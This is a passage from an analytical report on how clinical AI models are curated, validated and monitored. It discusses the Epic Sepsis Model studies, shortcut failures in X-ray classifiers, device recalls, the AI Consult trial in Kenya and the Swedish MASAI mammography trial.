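The fast-growing type makes up 5% of the cancers but 61% of those missed. A model that missed all 50 fast-growing cancers would still have an overall sensitivity of 93%. Labelling this type separately would reveal the problem here, but a smaller test set might leave it in doubt. With 200 cancers, only about ten would be fast-growing. If the model found four of them, its true sensitivity for the type could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

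Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a hidden fault in a model that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and benefit most from a diagnosis.

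The researchers describe three ways to look for such subgroups. In the first, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images by subgroup. This method showed that a hip-fracture model with 98% sensitivity overall found only 90% of subtle fractures. However, it cannot reveal a subgroup that the experts leave off the list.

Another way is to look for patterns in the model's errors. A radiologist discovered the drain problem this way, after noticing that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. But a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.

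Software can also cluster the images by the model's internal representation of them and compare the clusters' error rates. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

Later researchers labelled the drains in thousands of these chest X-rays so that others could check their models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used the labels in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* to test MedCLIP, a model trained on both images and medical text. Its AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier model. But software had produced the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and these were unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images and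 found drains in three that the software had labelled as having none. In another public chest X-ray collection, they found a picture of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

Developers can avoid some of these problems if they know how others put a dataset together. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations on what developers should be told. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations.

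Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who create datasets. They should describe where the data came from, how they selected patients, which groups are present or missing, and how clinical practice changed during data collection. They should also report known measurement problems. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so even accurately copied readings would mislead a model. Labels need the same scrutiny, such as when healthcare cost is used as a stand-in for need, an example the guidance gives.

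The other 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to build or test AI. Before testing, they should name the groups that a model might serve badly, including combinations such as young women. They should then check that the data represent these groups and the model's intended patients, and report the model's accuracy for each group. After that, they should look for unexpected poor performance in other groups. The recommendations call for adequate representation but do not specify how many patients that requires. They are also voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them.

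So far, few people seem to document health datasets in a standard format. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, searched for uses of five such formats and found 260 completed documents, only 18 of which described health datasets. Their search would have missed datasets documented in other ways.

The formats also leave out much of what STANDING Together recommends documenting. Heinke and colleagues broke its documentation recommendations down into 51 pieces of information. The most complete format, the Healthsheet, covered 29 of them, and 13, including bias introduced by labelling, appeared in none of the five formats. A developer could therefore have completed any of these forms without having to mention the fault in the healthcare cost algorithm.

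### How much curation improves a model

Researchers usually measure the benefit of curation by training one model on curated data and another on the original data. Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, using about 15,000 abdominal CT scans and their reports. They used a separate set of about 5,000 high-quality scans as a reference.

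Software ranked each scan in the larger set by how closely its image resembled one in the reference set, and did the same for its report. It then combined the two ranks into a score:

1/(60 + image rank) + 1/(60 + report rank)

A scan that ranks 30th on both lists scores 0.022, while one that ranks first for its image but 200th for its report scores 0.020. The formula therefore favours scans that rank well on both lists. The researchers kept the 4,500 scans with the highest scores.

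A model trained on those 4,500 scans recognised 30 common findings about as well as one trained on all 15,000. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, it scored slightly higher, 0.700 compared with 0.689, on a scale that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. This curation method favours scans that resemble the reference set, so it cannot remove a fault that the reference set shares.

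Curation can help much more when developers know which shortcut to remove. *MIMM-X* (2025) reports an experiment in which a patient's sex and age predicted fluid around the lungs in the training data, but the relationship was reversed in the test images. Most training methods produced models that were right only about half the time. Rebalancing the training data so that sex and age no longer predicted the disease worked much better, as did the paper's own method, which reached 70.4% accuracy. But rebalancing needed a much larger training set, and the researchers knew what to balance because they had created the shortcut themselves.

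Rebalancing data on the wrong attribute can make a model worse. When Patsatzi and colleagues evened out how often each disease appeared in their reference set, the model's score at the original hospital fell by 10% to 14%.

### Language models with unseen training data

Curation is harder for general language models, starting with the choice of target. The developer of an X-ray classifier can choose a medical target, such as an untreated collapsed lung. A general language model first learns to predict text, and clinicians later use it for tasks that the people who chose the text may not have considered.

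The amount of data also makes it hard for people to check every record. Even *Sage-Med* (2026), a specialised model for medical text and images, started with 232.8 million records and kept about 93.8 million after removing duplicates, irrelevant material and unreliable captions. Spending one second on each remaining record would take a person about three years without a break. Automated checks can handle that volume, but they are less likely than a person to catch problems such as a misleading choice of target.

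A hospital that buys a language model usually cannot see the training data, so it cannot check whether that data included the questions it uses to test the model. Researchers have to look for indirect signs. For *MedFact* (2025), a test of medical fact-checking, they gave models the first half of each text and asked them to continue it. The continuations hardly resembled the real second halves, which suggests that the models had not memorised the test. A model that had seen the same facts in different words could still have passed this check.

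*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes another check, which uses the order of a test's questions. A model that was not trained on the test should assign about the same probability to the questions in any order. If it assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions, the test was probably in its training data.

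Hospitals can at least curate the examples they put in a prompt, which also affect how well a model performs. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which GPT-4o judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. Without examples, it did about equally well for patients with light and dark skin. Adding examples improved its performance for patients with dark skin but worsened it for those with light skin.

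Janizek and colleagues developed a method for finding which visual features a model of this kind relies on. The method alters the model's internal representation of a feature and measures how the output changes. In tests with artificial images, it correctly identified the effect of a misleading feature 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between features and outputs. But their method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies do not give to users of most commercial models.

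### Faults nobody thought to look for

Curation, like an audit, can address only the faults that someone looks for or that a search happens to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checking accuracy for each recorded group misses failures caused by unrecorded image properties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the patients for whom a model fails may not fit any recorded category.

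Automatic clustering does not need a list of groups, but it cannot separate kinds of images that the network represents in almost the same way. The network may represent them this way because developers train it to ignore differences that should not affect the diagnosis, such as small changes in how a machine takes an image. It may still make more mistakes on one kind of image than another.

Curators cannot practically check every possible group of patients. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex, diabetes and previous surgery, can combine in 1,024 ways. A test set of 10,000 patients would have fewer than ten people in each combination on average. Even if the model worked equally well for everyone, testing each combination at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about 50 false alarms. Curators therefore have to choose which groups to examine, and a dataset can pass all their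 checks and still contain faults in the other groups.

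## Does validation before use predict safety in use?

Because curators cannot find every fault, the proposal also relies on tests of the finished model. These range from a quick calculation on stored records to a randomised trial that follows thousands of patients. Most hospitals have results from only the cheaper tests when they decide whether to install a model, and those results have sometimes been poor predictors of how models performed in use.

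### What each kind of test can show

Researchers can test a finished model in five main ways. The table lists them in order of how much they can reveal about the model's effect on patients.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Run the model on past patients from the same source as the training data | Whether the model learned more than the quirks of its training examples | Accuracy anywhere else |
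| External data | Run it on past patients from other places or times | Whether its accuracy carries over | Accuracy on a particular hospital's live data |
| Silent running | Run it live in a hospital but hide the outputs from staff | Local accuracy, missing inputs and the number of alerts | What staff would do with the outputs |
| Reader study | Give clinicians stored cases with and without the model | Whether the model improves or worsens their decisions | Decisions in a busy clinic, and the effect on patients |
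| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Assign patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to care with or without the model | Whether patients fare better | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

The earlier tests are still necessary when later ones are done. A reader study that uses prepared cases can go well even if the hospital's live data arrive late or incomplete, a problem that silent running would reveal. A trial that finds no benefit does not by itself show whether the model was inaccurate or the staff ignored it. When a manufacturer describes a model as validated, a buyer therefore needs to know which of these tests it passed.

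Different stages of evaluation have different reporting guidelines, such as TRIPOD+AI for studies of prediction models, DECIDE-AI for early use in clinics and CONSORT-AI for trials. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* points out that these guidelines make studies more transparent but do not guarantee sound methods or show that a model helps patients.

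### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The 2018 version of the Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers had shown how well it worked. Epic developed it on data from three health care organisations and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 (an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing).

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Its AUC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

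The count of 843 sepsis cases the model caught overstates its value, because clinicians had already given many of those patients antibiotics. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came largely from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. He accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in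 predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the model depended on what clinicians already knew. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

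| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random. The model has less data early in a stay, which could explain part of the fall. But a model that scores very well when researchers count all its predictions may be of little use to a clinician who does not yet suspect sepsis.

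One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. This version was simple enough for a person to read, and if Epic had published it, a hospital could have seen and questioned that input before relying on the score, as Rudin would want. Researchers at Michigan exposed the weakness without reading the model, which supports the case for validation, but by then the model had been in use for years.

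### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

This time the developer's figures were a fair guide to the model's accuracy elsewhere. In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it no longer seemed to depend heavily on following the clinicians.

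The comparison may slightly overstate the new version's performance. Staff saw its alerts, while the old version ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, so a live model can cause more of its own alerts to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change at any of the sites after the switch.

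The accuracy figures also leave out patients for whom the model had no usable score. In the first hour of care, its scores are too unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour before a blood count was available, and the researchers excluded them. The model therefore caught only about 42% of all cases at the threshold where it caught 60% of the remaining ones.

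False alarms were still common. At the same threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis during their stay. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin in the next 12 hours.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently across 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.94 with the sepsis definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 with the international definition and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance.

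The result also depended heavily on which patients the researchers included. With the international definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were to the emergency department and ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia counts toward a model's AUC, but a doctor on the ward needs the model to tell apart patients who are all fairly ill. The mix of patients may also help explain why Wong and colleagues found the highest AUC at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where half of the visits lasted about five hours or less.

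Before any alert reached a clinician, the hospitals learned from silent running that, at one possible threshold, the model would catch 82% of sepsis cases and staff would assess about nine patients for each one who had sepsis. A hospital without enough staff for this can choose a higher threshold or not use the model.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

Two randomised studies tested whether sepsis alerts improve treatment, and their results differed. In 2019, MetroHealth randomised emergency patients to care with or without Epic's alerts. Clinicians saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the alerts for another 313 stayed hidden, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Case Western Reserve University reported that patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics faster and had more days alive and out of hospital.

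MetroHealth used the first version of the model, which had done so badly at Michigan. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so an alert could have got the drug to the patient sooner even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. The study was small and took place in one emergency department, so another hospital might not see the same benefit.

The other study tested an alert for septic shock that used two machine-learning models. Hospital sites began showing the alerts to staff in a random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports early treatment rates of 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it, and no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

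A hospital therefore cannot infer the benefit of an alert from its AUC. The benefit also depends on whether clinicians act on the alert and whether they already act quickly without it, so a weak model that speeds up a slow step in care may help more than a stronger one that changes nothing.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from use, give a rough picture of what happens to AI devices in general. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of these, while others involved problems, such as physical hazards, that may have been unrelated to AI.

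Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices that reach the market by the same route. The 43% is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall within a year. The 43% may overstate how quickly faults emerge, because many of the devices were new and a recently cleared device can only have had an early recall.

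Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products faster. Large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for detecting faults, in which case a recall could reflect good monitoring.

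A second study gives weaker support for a link between validation and safety. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so their true rate could be slightly lower than that of devices with published studies or more than three times as high.

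Even a firm association would not prove that clinical studies prevent faults, because manufacturers that pay for studies may also engineer their devices more carefully. The absence of a recall does not show that a device is safe either, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can recall the product. If an opaque model misses a few more tumours than it should, people may have no reason to investigate it.

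### The TruDi reports

Manufacturers can also add AI to a device that surgeons already use. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system had been on sale for about three years when its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

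Nobody has established that TruDi's AI caused the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The rise in reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used the system. Reports rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). If surgeons had also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident, and it warns that reports alone cannot show what caused an injury. To test for a link, investigators would need to compare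 injuries per operation before and after the change, and check what the software displayed during each incident.

Reports about another company's monitors show how far complaints and confirmed errors can differ. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company was judging its own product, so its figure also needs independent confirmation.

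If the allegations about TruDi are true, clinician review would have offered little protection, because surgeons use a navigation system to locate instruments they cannot see and may have no quick way to tell that the display is wrong.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Researchers have evaluated AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics, in an observational study and a randomised trial. An early version ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in both studies runs automatically when a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis. GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but does not have to follow its advice.

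*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that an accuracy test would not have revealed. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next before the clinician had finished writing.

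Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda and at OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o, studied 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

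Part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The tool prompts clinicians to record more, and a physician who reads the notes later cannot tell whether the clinician forgot to ask a question or asked it but did not write it down.

The randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

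| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the clinics had different proportions of patients in the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects where patients were treated. The adjusted result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

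As in the earlier study, the clinicians' decisions looked better when judged from the records. Reviewers who read 2,000 of the records were more likely to approve of the treatment plan when the clinician had used AI Consult (odds ratio 1.71). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* credits the researcher Alastair Denniston with one explanation for the lack of benefit, which is that many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does.

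A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit. Suppose wrong treatment causes half of all treatment failures, and the tool prevents 13% of that half. The failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.87%. Researchers would need roughly 350,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

Clinicians also passed up much of the tool's good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. At most 82 of the other 716 cases involved advice that the panel rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 involved sound advice. Clinicians may have had good reasons that the record did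 not mention, but the result suggests that wrongly rejecting advice can be a bigger problem than wrongly accepting it when most of the advice is good.

The same review shows that a small safety check cannot rule out uncommon problems. Before the studies, Penda had audited the early version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in 99 usable cases. In the trial, the panel rated 1.1% of the red-alert outputs as unsafe and inappropriate, and another 3.1% as somewhat unsafe and inappropriate. The audit and the panel covered different versions of the tool and kinds of output, but an audit of 99 cases has about a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that occurs 1.1% of the time.

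During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died. Independent reviewers found no causal link to the tool in any of these cases. But the AI group had only 4,693 patients, so the tool could still cause serious harm to as many as one patient in about 1,600. The trial also tested only one model, from 2025. Penda designed the tool so that it could switch to another model. A newer one would probably give better advice, but a hospital or clinic that switched could not assume that the trial's results still applied.

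### A stethoscope that few doctors used

In a British trial of an AI stethoscope, doctors often left the device unused. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes the trial, TRICORDER, which covered 205 general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients. The stethoscope's three algorithms are designed to detect heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Over a year, practices that received the stethoscope did not detect significantly more heart failure than practices giving usual care.

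Doctors used the stethoscope in nearly 13,000 examinations. Even if the practices that had it looked after only half of the registered patients, they did fewer than one examination for every 50 of their patients. If a device doubled the detection of heart failure in 2% of patients, and those patients were at average risk, total detection would rise by only about 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect in a trial. Use declined in some practices because the stethoscope added steps to the appointment and did not connect well with the record system.

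Patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as patients not examined with it, and three times as many irregular rhythms detected. This is encouraging, but doctors decided whom to examine. They may well have chosen patients who were more likely to have heart disease because they were breathless or had an irregular pulse. The trial randomised practices rather than patients, so only the comparison between practices avoids this problem.

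Low uptake does little direct harm, since patients still get ordinary care. But it makes earlier tests of the algorithms' accuracy a poor basis for predicting how many extra cases the health service would find. A hospital could learn more by giving a device to a few clinics for several months and counting how often staff still use it at the end.

### How an unchanged model gets worse

A model that passes every test can still become less accurate through dataset shift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several sources of it, including changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems and how common a disease is.

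The simplest reason a model's performance can differ between hospitals is that the disease is more common in some than in others. About 13% of the newer Epic model's alerts were correct at Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients in the 2026 study had sepsis. At a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, only about 7% of alerts would be correct if the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

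Sensitivity and specificity can change too. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions. One possible reason is that cancer and its treatment can cause blood results that resemble signs of infection.

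A change in practice can be harder to spot because every entry in the record remains accurate. Suppose a model has learned that doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. If the hospital starts ordering the test for everyone who arrives by ambulance, the model will overestimate the risk for many of them. Staff who could read the model might foresee this when the hospital announced the policy, but with an opaque model they would probably find out from the alerts.

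Tuning a model on a hospital's own records, as Epic now allows, reduces the mismatch between that hospital's data and the data the developer trained the model on, but it cannot protect against later changes. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in performance at Mass General Brigham, but their study lasted less than six months.

### Monitoring after release

Defenders of opaque models rely on monitoring to catch such changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals track how well a model ranks patients, its calibration, its results in different groups, missing data and how often clinicians override it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that each model needs a named owner, a record of which version is running, and criteria the hospital sets in advance for reassessing it, such as a rise in false alarms, a new type of scanner or a change in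 the data feed.

Staff can investigate some warning signs before they know which patients had sepsis. For example, the average sepsis score might double overnight, or a laboratory value might go missing for half of the patients. These signs can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate.

Measuring accuracy takes longer, especially for small groups. Michigan's figures in the 2026 study include 1,345 patients with sepsis over four months, of whom 32 were Asian. At that rate, collecting 100 cases among Asian patients would take about a year. If the model caught 60 of them, its true sensitivity in that group could be from about 50% to 70%. A fall of ten percentage points could therefore go undetected for a year or more.

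Monitoring is also difficult because a successful model changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose 100 patients trigger a sepsis alert and 20 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alerts lead to prompt antibiotics that prevent half of those cases, the records will show only ten correct alerts. The measured positive predictive value will be 10% instead of 20%, and the hospital may switch off a model that is helping patients. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to deal with the effect of clinicians' behaviour on such measurements. Hiding the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, as MetroHealth did in its study, would give a fair comparison, but is hard to justify once a hospital believes the alerts save lives.

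Hospitals have little tested guidance on monitoring the performance of clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, a third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* calls for research on which results should trigger action and how to check a model when the true diagnoses arrive late or not at all. It also says buyers should not treat permission to sell a product as enough evidence that it will be safe in their own setting.

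Clinicians often stop being involved once a model is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention, and 12 studies are too few to represent health care as a whole. Where no such arrangement exists, a nurse who notices that the alerts make less sense than before has nobody to tell, and the hospital loses one of its earliest warnings.

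## Do a clinician and a model together outperform either alone?

Reviewing a model's outputs takes clinicians time that they could spend on other patients. The review is easiest to justify if the clinician and the model do better together than either would alone. A hospital gains from adding a model if the pair does better than the clinician, and gains from keeping the review if the pair also does better than the model. In trials, pairs have often done better than clinicians alone but seldom better than a strong model alone.

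### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining an opaque model with clinician review comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomised to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

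The AI software was a neural network that its developers had trained and validated on more than 200,000 past examinations, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026). It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

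About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 1,000 women, that means about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
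| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that readers missed. If a low score led a radiologist to search less carefully and overlook a tumour, that tumour could later be diagnosed as an interval cancer.

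Under the trial's protocol, AI support would count as non-inferior if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than that of double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is within the margin, the trial showed that AI support was non-inferior. It did not show superiority, because the interval includes no difference. AusDoc's headline treats the 12% fall as an established effect, whereas the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls it non-significant. If the true fall is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

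The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it mostly reflects more cancers found at screening rather than fewer interval cancers. Researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI support and 262 without, while Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. AI support thus found about 77 more cancers at screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

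Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, so AI support only found them earlier. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding them would lead to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. The European position paper considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Following the women through another screening round would help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because if AI support found cancers earlier, the women in that group should have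 fewer left to find.

The trial took place at four screening sites in south-west Sweden, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience. AJMC notes that less experienced readers might get different results. They could gain more from the marks on the images or be less willing to disagree with a low score.

### Comparing the readers separately

MASAI compared one radiologist using AI, or two for the highest-risk mammograms, with two radiologists working without it. It did not test the AI alone, but another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that for every 100 cancers found by two radiologists in that study, one radiologist with AI found about 104 (95% confidence interval 100 to 109) and the AI alone found about 98 (93 to 104). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists. Adding a radiologist to the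 AI increased the number of cancers found by around 6%.

ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and any image the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This outperformed ordinary double reading, though it saves no reading time.

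In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study compared radiologists with and without AI. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, and did not recall significantly more women. They also found more cancers with AI in routine care. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's national programme, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither the German study nor the Danish programme randomised women, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

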